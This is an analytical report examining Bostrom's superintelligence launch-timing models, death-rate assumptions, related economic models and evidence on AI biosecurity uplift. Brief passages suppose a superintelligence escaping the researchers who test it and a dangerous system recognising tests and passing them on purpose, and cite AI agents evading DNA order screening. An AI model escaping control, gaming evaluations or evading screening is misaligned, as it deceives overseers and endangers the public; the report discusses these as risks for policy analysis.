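The view most damaging to Bostrom's case is one he calls the "full cup", which holds that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but years beyond that add little. Most of the 1,400 years would then be worth almost nothing. The old would have little to gain from longer life, the young could lose a normal lifespan, and the best launch date would be much later. Bostrom answers that people undervalue old age because it now comes with illness, loneliness and loss of ability, none of which would remain after a successful launch. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would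 give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is decent evidence that old people value the time they have left, but much weaker evidence about whether a person would want a thousand more years.

Bostrom thinks family ties make little difference, since grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake.

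Bostrom writes in the abstract that giving priority to the worse off "further shortens timelines", but he never estimates by how many months or years. The claim that timelines shorten at all holds only if readers accept his way of deciding who is worse off.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The basic model assumes that somebody could launch superintelligence today and that safety research always advances at the same rate. Bostrom then drops both assumptions. He separates the time until a system is ready to launch from any deliberate pause between that moment and its release. (He uses the terms artificial general intelligence and superintelligence without a sharp distinction, saying that his argument doesn't depend on one.)

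Until the system exists, researchers can study only weaker ones. Once it exists, they can examine the real thing, run it under restrictions and perhaps use its abilities to speed up their own work. He expects this to bring a burst of progress, a "safety windfall", which fades as researchers solve the easier problems. In his scenarios, launch risk falls at these rates once the system is ready:

- 70% a year for the first 0.3 years;
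- 25% a year for the next year;
- 5% or 10% a year for the following five years;
- 2% a year after that.

The first two stages last about 16 months and together cut launch risk by 48% (own arithmetic). Suppose launch risk is 50% today and falls by 5% a year, and a system will be ready in five years. By then the risk is 39%. The best pause is 1.3 years, which brings the risk down to 20% before the developers launch.

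Across the eight scenarios in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best pauses are mostly between a few months and a few years. Those lengths are largely products of the model's assumptions rather than findings. Of the 56 combinations of scenario and starting risk, 44 call for a pause. In 32 of those 44, the best pause ends exactly when one of the assumed stages does, after 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years (own count). If the productive period lasted three years instead of 16 months, many of the recommended pauses would lengthen to match. The model still supports the more general lesson that developers should keep pausing while research is quick and launch once it slows down, as long as the remaining risk is tolerable.

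The advice to hurry comes from a version of the model in which developers can also shorten the time before the system is ready. In one example, the system would arrive in ten years, and the launch risk is 50% today and falls by 5% a year until then. If developers could have the system immediately, the best plan would be to build it now, pause for 1.3 years and then launch, 8.7 years before the system would otherwise have existed. Bostrom's motto for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until the system exists and slow down just before releasing it.

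In this example, launching early carries a 26% extinction risk. Waiting the ten years and then pausing for 1.3 years would have reduced it to 16% (own arithmetic). Launching a decade sooner justifies the extra ten percentage points only because people in the model die at 2.5% a year and discount the future by 3%. The first half of the motto therefore depends on ordinary death just as much as the basic model does. The second half assumes less, because anyone who believes in the windfall, including someone who cares only about extinction, has a reason to want a pause at that point.

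The phased model also puts all the danger at the moment of launch, so building the system, testing it and using it for research carry no risk of their own. That is optimistic, because a machine capable enough to do the safety research might also be able to escape from the people studying it. If the period between building the system and launching it is itself dangerous, reaching that period sooner is less attractive. Bostrom does allow ordinary mortality to rise or fall once such systems exist, but this changes how many people die while waiting, and testing still carries no risk in the model.

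### Letting tests decide

If developers fix the launch date in advance, they can't act on what they learn during the pause. In another version of the model, they don't know the launch risk and start by treating seven values from 1% to 99% as equally likely, with an average of 50%. Each time research has cut the risk by another fifth, they test the system, which fails with a probability equal to its current launch risk. After each result, they update their beliefs and decide again whether to launch or wait.

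Tests like these can identify terrible systems but not moderately dangerous ones. If a system that is ready today has an 80% launch risk, that risk falls to 64% by the first test and 51% by the second, so the system has an 18% chance of passing both. A system that starts at 5% has a 93% chance of passing both (own arithmetic). Bostrom acknowledges that his tests usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

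Testing always helps, but it doesn't always cause delay. When the system arrives in five years and safety progress is 10% a year both before then and in the five-year stage, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3.0 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. When the system is ready immediately and safety progress in the five-year stage is again 10% a year, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. The higher risk can be worth accepting because the developers launch early mainly when the tests have gone well. Testing improves expected value by 0.06% to 3.58%, and Bostrom says the gains are small because he made the tests rare and insensitive.

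Bostrom notes that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to let a bad result stop the launch. The system also has to behave in tests as it would after release. If a dangerous system could recognise a test and pass it on purpose, a pass would be little evidence of safety, and the developers would launch early in exactly the cases where they should have waited.

### The limits Bostrom sets

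In the preface to the web version, Bostrom asks readers not to fixate on specific numbers. He had planned a second analysis from the impersonal view, which also counts the lives of possible future people, but left it for later work that "might never get done". Replying to comments there, he says he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, only that it may be part of a more plausible mixture of views. He also leaves out what he calls arcane considerations, such as whether we live in a simulation, whether digital minds have moral status and how to treat infinite values. He thinks these matter but are too hard to handle in the same model.

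The single moment of launch is also a simplification. Superintelligence might arrive through many small advances and releases. Bostrom expects the same trade-offs to apply in that case but does not show that they do.

In the PDF, Bostrom writes that it becomes "clear" that our individual life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon. In the web version he writes "plausible" instead, which fits the models better. "Reasonably soon" is also broad, since for someone who starts from a risk of 95% that falls by 10% a year, it means waiting 15 and a half years.

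Bostrom says that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". The models assume that somebody can set the launch date, but in reality no one controls it, different groups want different dates, and an attempt to delay could backfire in many ways that the formulas leave out. He offers the motto about the harbor only for readers who insist on a practical recommendation, and he still advises them to be ready to slow down in the final stage, where he thinks a brief pause could do the most good.

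## Which hazard carries the argument

In Bostrom's model, a successful launch cuts each person's yearly chance of dying from 2.5% to 0.07%. That drop combines everything superintelligence might protect people from, so it doesn't show whether the case for haste comes from curing old age or from preventing wars and pandemics. We can find out by running the formulas separately for each. Unless otherwise noted, the calculations in this section are this report's own and assume that launch risk falls by 10% a year.

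### Catastrophe and ageing, one at a time

The yearly death rate is m₀ before launch and m₁ after it. As before, the tolerable risk is 1 − m₁/m₀ if the choice is between launching now and never launching, and the break-even risk is (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

Suppose that AI prevents every catastrophe but does nothing about ageing. Before launch, people die at 2.5% a year from ordinary causes and 0.1% a year from catastrophes, the latter rate being slightly above Ord's estimate. After launch, only the 2.5% remains. Life expectancy rises from 38.5 years to 40, and an extra year and a half doesn't justify a large risk of dying today. The tolerable risk falls from 97% to 3.8%, and the break-even risk from 18.6% to 0.8%. If the catastrophic hazard is 0.01% a year, close to the superforecasters' figure for extinction, life expectancy rises by only about two months.

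| What a successful launch does | Death rate before | Death rate after | Tolerable risk, now or never | Break-even risk if waiting is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends ageing only | 2.5% | 0.07% | 97% | 18.6% |
| Removes a 0.1% catastrophic hazard only | 2.6% | 2.5% | 3.8% | 0.8% |
| Removes a 0.01% catastrophic hazard only | 2.51% | 2.5% | 0.4% | 0.08% |
| Ends ageing and removes the 0.1% hazard | 2.6% | 0.07% | 97% | 19.2% |
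| Ends ageing but leaves the 0.1% hazard | 2.6% | 0.17% | 93% | 18.5% |

Adding catastrophes to the full model barely changes the break-even risk. It stays at 18.5% even in the last row, where the remaining hazard would cut life after launch from 1,400 years to 583. Waiting gives safety research time to raise the chance of reaching those years, but people may also die before launch. Shortening life after launch therefore reduces both the gain and the loss from waiting by about the same proportion.

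Catastrophe alone would produce a break-even risk of 18.6% only if the hazard were about 3% a year, which is nearly forty times Ord's figure. At that rate, a person who didn't die of something else first would have a 95% chance of dying in a catastrophe within a century.

The hazard in this model is a person's own chance of being killed, so disasters that leave survivors count too. Superforecasters' middle estimates for large pandemics and nuclear wars came to 1.7 million expected deaths a year, and experts' came to 3.3 million. Dividing by 8.2 billion people and adding each group's extinction hazard gives a total hazard of about 0.03% a year for superforecasters and 0.08% for experts. The break-even risks are then 0.2% and 0.6%, and even the experts' maximum gives only 1.5%.

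Binder's model, which values only humanity's survival, gave about 1% for a hazard of 0.1%. The figure here is slightly lower, at 0.8%, because people who will soon die of old age gain less from being safe from nuclear war.

So anyone who uses Bostrom's numbers to argue for building AI quickly is relying on AI to produce a treatment for ageing. Andreessen's examples in the manifesto were car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, and launching an AI that prevented only those deaths would be worth very little risk.

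### A death rate three times too high

The introduction to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* puts deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. But the paper's timing model assumes an annual death rate of 2.5%, which for 8.2 billion people means 205 million deaths a year, or about 560,000 a day.

The discrepancy comes from turning an average into a constant rate. If people have 40 years left on average and their chance of dying never changes, that chance must be 2.5% a year. At that rate, 22% of the people now alive would die within ten years. In reality, most people's risk of dying stays low for decades and then climbs steeply, so a population can have an average of 40 years left while losing only about 0.75% of its members this year.

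This affects the timing of a launch, but not the choice between launching now and never launching, which depends only on the average. In Bostrom's model, a successful launch gives an 85-year-old the same 1,400 years as a 20-year-old, so the loss from a year's delay depends on how many people die that year, whatever their age. The relevant rate is therefore today's actual death rate, 0.75%.

At that rate, the break-even risk falls from 18.6% to 6.0%. When launch risk is 20%, waiting a year adds about 20 years to expected life, because fewer people die before the launch. Under Bostrom's assumption, it adds less than one year, because waiting stops helping after eight months. If the death rate stayed at 0.75%, the best wait with a starting risk of 20% would be about 11 years instead of eight months.

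Eleven years is an upper limit, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. A proper correction would combine a life table, which gives the chance of dying at each age, with the number of people of each age. A rough substitute is a Gompertz curve, in which the death rate of people now alive starts at 0.75% and rises by a constant proportion each year. That proportion must be about 3.7% for the average remaining life to be Bostrom's 40 years. The break-even formula still holds at each moment, with that moment's death rate in place of m₀.

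| Launch risk today | Best wait at 2.5% a year | At a constant 0.75% | At 0.75% and rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | none |
| 10% | none | 4.8 years | 3.5 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 11.4 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 20.1 years | 14.9 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 24.6 years | 18.2 years |

The last column depends somewhat on the shape of the curve. Bostrom's figure of 40 years is somewhat too low, because it starts from life expectancy at birth, and a 30-year-old has already survived childhood. If the average is 45 years instead, the best wait starting from a 20% risk is 8.9 years.

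The correction also makes the launch date matter more. At a 20% launch risk, waiting for the best date adds about one year to an expected 1,120 years with Bostrom's death rate, and about 80 years with the rising rate.

With 8.2 billion people alive, launching today at a 20% risk means an expected 1.6 billion deaths. If people wait 8.4 years, about 580 million of those now alive die first, and the launch then carries an 8.3% risk, which adds about 630 million expected deaths, for a total of 1.2 billion. So if someone puts today's launch risk at 20% and expects this rate of safety progress, they should expect the delay to save roughly 400 million lives, even if AI would otherwise have prevented nearly all the deaths during the wait.

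The case for an immediate launch still holds at a risk of 5%, though by a much smaller margin than before. It also holds at higher risks if safety research is slow. When launch risk falls by only 1% a year, the break-even risk is 39%, compared with 69% at Bostrom's death rate.

Whether the death rate rises during the wait depends partly on which people the model counts. The last column includes only people alive today. If decision-makers reconsider every year and include the children born in the meantime, the death rate stays closer to 0.75%, and the best wait is closer to 11 years. As long as safety research continues, rerunning the model later gives a shorter wait. This addresses the concern of one reader of the web version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, who worried that a model that counts only the living would recommend the same delay whenever anyone ran it, so the launch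 would never come. If the first recommended wait is 11 years, rerunning the model after five years gives a lower launch risk and a recommended wait of about six years.

Another reader complained that the paper takes the standpoint of a person over 60 with cancer and no family. The complaint was mainly about Bostrom's treatment of other routes to longer life, but it also applies to the death rate. A constant 2.5% is far too high for most people alive today, and using it treats everyone as if they were as impatient as older people.

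### How much comes from impatience

Bostrom recognises that his conclusions depend on ageing. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years without superintelligence, he writes, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching it. Those 50 years would then carry about as much risk of death as less than ten years do now. In what appears to be his reply to readers, he adds that if people could somehow become safe individually and collectively, the person-affecting view would favour a "much slower and more risk-averse pace".

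One of his tests seems to contradict this. He assumes that ordinary mortality falls to its post-launch level of 1/1,400 a year as soon as a system is ready, so launching no longer protects anyone from ageing. The recommended pauses get longer, "but not dramatically so". They should get much longer if the argument depends mainly on ordinary deaths.

One reason is that safety research in this version is fastest at the beginning, so long pauses achieve little. The other is that the test assumes life after launch is twice as good and people discount the future by 3% a year, which gives them a reason to hurry even if nobody is dying.

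To see how much of the haste comes from impatience, we can return to the simpler model with steady safety progress and leave out the diminishing value of extra years. With discounting and a better life after launch, the break-even risk is 24.7% at Bostrom's death rate and 15.5% at the actual one. If the death rate before launch were already 1/1,400 a year, so that the launch saved nobody from ageing, the break-even risk would still be 11.3%, about three-quarters of the 15.5%.

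This is a reason to want superintelligence early, but it is a much weaker accusation against people who want to slow it down, because making someone wait for a better life isn't killing them. If we count only the deaths, without discounting or improvements in quality of life, the break-even risk is the 6.0% found above.

### Jones's model

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept for faster economic growth, then adds longer lives as a separate benefit. Because he treats the two benefits separately, his model is a useful check on the split between ageing and everything else. The numbers here come from the 2023 working paper, which a journal published the following year.

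He starts from what Americans are willing to pay for safety, which puts the value of a year of life at about $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. In his first model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but risks extinction each year it runs. Society should keep using it until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals growth divided by the yearly extinction risk. That limit is 10 if the risk is 1% and 5 if it is 2%. Since a year of life is already worth about six years of consumption, at 2% society should never switch the AI on.

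How long it takes to get from six to ten depends on γ, which Jones, like Trammell and Aschenbrenner, uses to measure diminishing marginal utility. The higher γ is, the faster extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, people should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction.

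When γ is above 1, there is a limit to how much wealth can improve a year of life. If γ is 2, a year with infinite consumption is worth a sixth more than a year at today's average American consumption, and if γ is 3, it is worth a twelfth more. Few people would risk their lives for so small an improvement. Extra years of life have no such limit in the model, because each one adds a full year's value. Jones describes falls in mortality as "in the same units" as existential risk.

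In Jones's second model, AI carries a one-off risk of extinction, raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, and in some versions also halves mortality from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth taking. The first and last columns of results are from Jones, and we calculated the middle one from his formula, with growth left at 2%.

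| γ | Faster growth only | Longer lives only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 28% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 25.8% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 25.4% | 26.5% |

Unless γ is close to 1, nearly all the tolerable risk comes from longer lives. Even an AI that made everyone infinitely rich on its first day, but didn't reduce mortality, would justify a risk of only 7.1% when γ is 2, or 2.6% when γ is 3.

Jones doesn't include catastrophes from other causes, but his formula can. When γ is 2, the tolerable risk is 4.9% if AI removes a 0.1% yearly catastrophic hazard and changes nothing else, and 0.5% if that hazard is 0.01%. If AI instead cuts ordinary mortality to Bostrom's 0.07% a year, the tolerable risk is 48%. Bostrom's answers for catastrophes are similar, at 3.8% and 0.4%, but his answer for ageing is 97%, about twice Jones's, mainly because Jones discounts the future. In both models, treating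 ageing justifies far more risk than preventing catastrophes does.

Both models add up years of life, so whichever benefit adds the most years will count most in both, and their agreement isn't confirmation from data. Jones's γ describes how quickly extra money loses value, whereas Bostrom's describes how quickly extra years of life do. Someone who thinks a second century of life is worth much less than the first could accept everything Jones says about wealth and still reject the 26% figure.

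Jones also points out that his model treats the certain death of 10% of the population and a 10% chance of extinction as equally bad, because each gives a person a 10% chance of dying. Many people think extinction is worse, which would lower the tolerable risks. Poorer people gain more from extra consumption, so in his model they should accept more risk than rich people.

Jones also finds that people who care more about the distant future accept less risk of extinction if AI brings only wealth but, counterintuitively, more if it also halves mortality. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption from the start, a lower discount rate cuts the tolerable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% in the first case and raises it from 30% to 91% in the second. It rises in the second case because later generations would also live longer and, since Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, longer lives make the population grow faster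 forever. In a second example, where the number of births each year stays constant, the tolerable risk is 50%.

All these figures are for a choice between deploying the AI now and never deploying it. Jones acknowledges that it may be better to wait until the risk is lower. If consumption is held constant, halving mortality gives a tolerable risk of 25% when the only alternative is never deploying the AI, but a break-even risk of 4% when waiting is allowed. As with Bostrom, the large number comes from comparing deployment with a permanent ban.

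### Growth without AI, and pauses

Tom Houlden (2024), in "The AI Dilemma", a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends Jones's first model. In the original, all growth stops when people switch the AI off, which makes AI look better than it should. Houlden lets the economy keep growing by 2% a year after the switch-off. With γ close to 1 and an extinction risk of 1% a year, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15, which lowers the total risk from about 31% to 14%. At higher values of γ the change is smaller, because the best length of time in the original model was already only a few years.

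He also explains why the tolerable risks settle near 25% when lives get longer. As γ rises, extra wealth eventually adds almost no value, so nearly all the gain comes from living longer. If people discount their own future by 1% a year and mortality falls from 1% to 0.5%, the value of a life rises by a third, and a 25% risk of losing it exactly cancels that gain.

Houlden then considers a six-month pause that reduces the AI's yearly extinction risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The AI would raise growth to 30% a year, so the pause delays a great deal of wealth. The pause is worthwhile only when γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%. It raises the value of the future by 3.27% in the best case and lowers it by around 0.4% in the cases where it isn't worthwhile.

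These results don't support the claim that delay costs lives, though they might seem to favor acceleration. In this part of Houlden's model, the population is constant and AI cures nobody, so the only loss from a pause is delayed income. Background catastrophes affect the results only through the discount rate. He notes that a 1% yearly chance of extinction from other causes has the same effect as discounting the future by 1% a year. A background hazard of 0.1% a year would therefore make up a twentieth of a total discount rate of 2%.

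His original table of the best pause lengths suggested that no pause was justified in most cases. In August 2025, Houlden reported that an error in the code had made it stop at the best answer nearby instead of searching all possible lengths. The corrected code finds worthwhile pauses in cases where the table had shown none, so the old table is not sound evidence against pausing.

Jones's figure of $10 million for an American life also implies that cutting launch risk by one percentage point is worth $100,000 to each person. Spending $400 per person on safety, or 1% of average consumption, would be worthwhile if it lowered each person's chance of being killed by AI by more than 0.004 percentage points. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a talk at the International Monetary Fund, Jones (2025) lists a newer paper of his on how much to spend on reducing AI's existential risk.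 People who want AI mainly so that they can live longer have the same selfish reason to pay for making it safe, and faster safety progress would lower the launch risk they should be willing to accept.

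## How much danger advanced AI would remove, and how soon

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* assumes that everyone's yearly chance of dying drops to 0.07% on the day of a successful launch. Real medicine is slower, because somebody has to discover a treatment, test it on patients, manufacture it and get it to people who may live a day's travel from a hospital. The catastrophe models make a similar simplification. McAleese justifies it almost by definition, arguing that an aligned superintelligence would not be a danger itself and that its intelligence would make it powerful enough to remove every other danger. But that power may achieve little if removing a danger requires governments to cooperate and they refuse.

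Unless credited to a source, the calculations in this section are this report's own and assume that launch risk falls by 10% a year.

### From discovery to fewer deaths

A new drug typically takes about ten years to get from its first human trial to approval, and about nine in ten drugs that enter trials fail. Approved drugs then take more years to reach patients worldwide.

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei predicted that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He accepts that clinical trials take time, but argues that many are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. A drug that clearly works could be tested in a smaller, shorter trial.

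Early evidence on AI-designed drugs supports only part of this. Jayatunga and colleagues reviewed the trial record in 2024 and found that 80–90% of these drugs had passed the first stage of human trials, which mainly tests safety. That is well above the usual rate. Of the very few that had got as far as the second stage, which tests whether a drug works, about 40% had passed. That is close to the usual rate, but with so few drugs the figure could easily change.

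Bostrom thinks AI systems slightly weaker than superintelligence are unlikely to reduce mortality much in a short time, because many treatments have to go through long trials and then need more time to reach enough people. Treatments invented by a superintelligence would face the same obstacles, but his model includes no delay for them.

A treatment for ageing would be especially slow to test. Covid vaccine trials could finish within months partly because so many people were catching the disease. Researchers would have to wait 50 years to show directly that a drug lets 50-year-olds live past 100. The wait would be shorter if regulators accepted an earlier sign, such as a blood test that predicts lifespan. Superintelligence might find such a test, but regulators would still need a reason to trust it.

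Slow trials alone barely weaken the case for an early launch, however. If treatments arrive ten years after the launch, launching a year later still delays them by a year, and roughly as many people die because of the delay as would without the ten-year lag. Adding that lag to Bostrom's model lowers the break-even risk only from 18.6% to 18.5%. But the delay then kills different people, those who would otherwise have lived just long enough to get the treatments. The 170,000 people who die today, and the 620 million or more who will die over the next ten years, would die even if the launch were tomorrow, so quoting today's death toll as the harm of today's delay is misleading.

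The lag matters much more if people can shorten it during a pause. Suppose treatments now take ten years to reach patients, and governments use a five-year pause to build enough trial capacity to cut this to six. Treatments would then arrive in 11 years instead of ten, so the pause would delay them by one year rather than five. A year without new discoveries may also delay treatments very little if more promising drugs are already waiting than hospitals can test. But superintelligence could pick better candidates from the drugs that are waiting. If three in ten succeeded instead of one, the same trials would produce three times as many medicines.

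### If AI prevents half of all deaths

Bostrom assumes that launching advanced AI would prevent about nine in ten of the deaths that now occur each year. If it instead halved everyone's chance of dying at every age, but people still aged, the number of deaths caused by a year's delay would fall by somewhat less than half, while the years of life lost would fall by more than 99%.

| What a successful launch does | Deaths prevented in a year | Further life for each person saved | Years of life lost by a year's delay |
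|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts the death rate to 0.07% | 56 million | 1,400 years | 78 billion |
| Halves the death rate at every age | 31 million | about 20 years | 0.6 billion |

The difference comes from what happens to the people who survive. In the first case, someone saved this year has stopped ageing and can expect 14 more centuries. In the second, most of the people saved are old, and they soon die of something else. (The 20 years are a rough assumption that allows for the children and young adults among them.)

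An adult's chance of dying in a given year doubles about every eight years of age, so halving it would give a 60-year-old about the same chance as a 52-year-old has today. That adds at most about eight years of life. Such a small gain justifies accepting much less risk at launch. At today's actual death rate, the break-even risk falls from 6.0% to about 1.2%. It stays between 0.6% and 1.8% if the people saved live another 10 to 30 years on average.

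Bostrom assumes a constant death rate, which hides most of this effect. In his model, halving the rate from 2.5% a year to 1.25% doubles remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 80, and the break-even risk is still 9.6%. But a medicine that only halved the death rate would not give the average 30-year-old another 80 years, because the remaining risk would keep rising with age.

If an AI could prevent half of all deaths, each year without it would mean tens of millions of early deaths. Even so, it would justify a launch risk of only about 1%, because people would be risking about 40 years of life to gain eight.

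### Catastrophes, cause by cause

If superintelligence removes only a share s of the background hazard b, the break-even risk in Binder's model becomes sb/(sb + r), because waiting adds only the hazard that AI would have removed. An AI that removes half the hazard justifies about half as much launch risk. This version of the model uses the chance of surviving to a fixed date, since a hazard that lasted forever would eventually end humanity.

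The table applies the formula to Ord's estimates, assuming that AI removes one cause completely and does nothing about the others.

| Cause removed | Existential hazard a year | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| All natural causes | 0.0001% | 0.001% |
| Nuclear war | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| Engineered pandemics | 0.034% | 0.3% |
| Unforeseen and other human-made dangers | 0.054% | 0.5% |

**Asteroids and supervolcanoes** are the dangers that depend least on politics. McAleese suggests an aligned superintelligence could develop protective technology or settle space, so that civilisation would survive the loss of Earth. But he cites only about a one-in-a-million existential risk from asteroids per century, and people are already learning to deflect them. In 2022 NASA changed an asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it. Nobody can stop a supervolcano, though AI might help people grow food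 after an eruption.

**Nuclear war** is mostly a political problem. Bostrom hopes that aligned superintelligence could advise leaders on the consequences of their decisions and help countries coordinate to avoid war. Good advice might prevent a war that would start from a false alarm or a misjudgement, but it would do less to stop a leader who understands the danger and threatens war anyway. Experts in the 2024 nuclear survey thought that six known policies would halve the risk, but doubted that governments would adopt them. Superintelligence could get such policies adopted only if it were persuasive enough to change leaders' minds or powerful enough to overrule them. Many governments would regard an AI that could overrule them as a threat in itself.

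AI could help more with **pandemics**. It could spot outbreaks sooner, design vaccines and check synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences. According to a Wired report listed by Homeland Security Newswire, the startup Radical Numerics has built a model that the company says can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection. Politics matters here too, because governments have to pay for factories and stockpiles before an outbreak. After Covid, they spent less on preparation than Ord had hoped.

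McAleese writes that if biology becomes so easy that almost anyone can cause a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, preventing one might take universal surveillance or much better global coordination. Superintelligence could make that surveillance work, but somebody would have to control it, and that control could lead to a permanent tyranny, which some people fear as another existential risk.

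The importance of political resistance depends on which disasters are counted. Suppose superintelligence ends large pandemics but leaves nuclear war as likely as before. Ord's existential hazard then falls by about 44%, and nearly all the remaining hazard comes from his two catch-all categories rather than nuclear war. Among disasters with survivors, nuclear war accounts for more expected deaths than pandemics, so on the experts' middle estimates the total falls only from 3.3 million a year to about 2 million. In that case, models that assume AI ends both overstate the benefit of an early launch, even if the technology works perfectly.

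### Whether AI makes epidemics more likely

AI can also increase the hazards it is supposed to remove. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first without conditions and then under various assumptions about AI. The experts' medians were:

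| Assumption | Chance in the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row are measures by AI companies to stop users getting round a model's restrictions, and a law requiring sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

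Most participants expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030, but the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Someone who takes the experts' conditional forecasts literally would therefore use 1.5% instead of 0.3%. But experts who expected this result years later may have been imagining an AI that was also more capable in other ways. Learning that a 2025 model had passed the test might have changed their view of the test more than their view of the danger.

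A laboratory trial gives some reason for that doubt. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks modelling how scientists make a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The participants got no technical instruction. All of them could use the internet, and half also had the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

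Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference isn't statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further, with a higher proportion completing 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

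Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This fits the common view that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skills people learn by watching and doing. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) give a different explanation in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. Their analysis of the participants' conversations, done for SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, found that the models had often given wrong advice and that 2026 models are more accurate. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, the trial's result is already out of date, and repeating the trial with current models could produce a larger effect.

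AI helped novices much more when they worked only on computers. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks that allowed a comparison. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices' remaining errors came partly from how they used the models. A person planning an attack would still have to do the physical work, but that becomes less of an obstacle as more laboratories automate their experiments.

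The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the evidence of real-world help "mixed". In one recent study it describes, AI without safeguards substantially helped people with tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies had found little or no effect, but the report warns that they were small and quickly became outdated.

A large increase in novices' ability might raise the overall danger by a smaller proportion. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said that if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, they would expect human-caused outbreaks to become about twice as likely. The risk presumably rises less because most people who could make a virus don't want to, and because laboratory accidents also cause outbreaks.

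### What the extra biological risk does to the case for speed

A rise in risk from 0.3% to 1.5% a year adds few expected deaths compared with ordinary mortality. If the average epidemic killed 25 million people, about as many as Ord attributes to Covid, the increase would mean 300,000 more expected deaths a year. AI could offset that by preventing one in 200 ordinary deaths. By this count, an accelerationist can accept the experts' forecast and still have a good case for medical AI.

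The increase matters more if only survival counts. If epidemics able to end humanity became five times as likely, like the smaller epidemics in the survey, Ord's total background hazard would rise from 0.077% to about 0.21% a year, and the break-even launch risk would rise from 0.7% to 2.0%. With safeguards as effective as the experts expected, the break-even launch risk would rise only to about 0.8%.

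This rise is a reason to hurry if existing models cause it, but a reason to wait if future models do. The same is true of the engineered pandemic that Noah Smith fears. Developers can't reach superintelligence without first building the systems just below it, which are the ones the survey's experts worried about.

Safeguards are a third option that doesn't require superintelligence. The United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a Science headline carried by Homeland Security Newswire. But the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that AI agents have outperformed the median human expert at evading DNA order screening. If that holds in practice, the experts' 0.4% figure is too optimistic, and companies will have to keep improving their screening as the models improve.

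### When mortality changes before the launch

Bostrom thinks that if systems close to superintelligence suddenly change the death rate before anyone launches full superintelligence, they are more likely to raise it than lower it. They could spread the ability to make biological weapons, control huge swarms of drones, destabilise politics or raise the stakes between great powers enough to start a war, while any medical benefits would have to wait for trials.

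He models both directions. The table shows the best pause length if a system is ready today and safety research advances in his four stages, slowing to 5% a year in the third. The "lower discounting" column discounts later years by 1.5% per year, and the other columns by 3%.

| Launch risk today | Death rate stays at 2.5% | Falls to 0.07% | Falls to 0.07%, lower discounting | Doubles to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
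| 5% | 3.6 months | 4.9 months | 1.3 years | 2.9 months |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years | 6.6 months |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years | 2.6 years |

Bostrom says that a fall in mortality doesn't lengthen the pause dramatically, which is fair for the top two rows but not for the others. At a launch risk of 50%, the best pause becomes almost five times as long, even at his usual discount rate. People who think launch risk is high therefore have a lot to gain from medical progress that doesn't depend on superintelligence.

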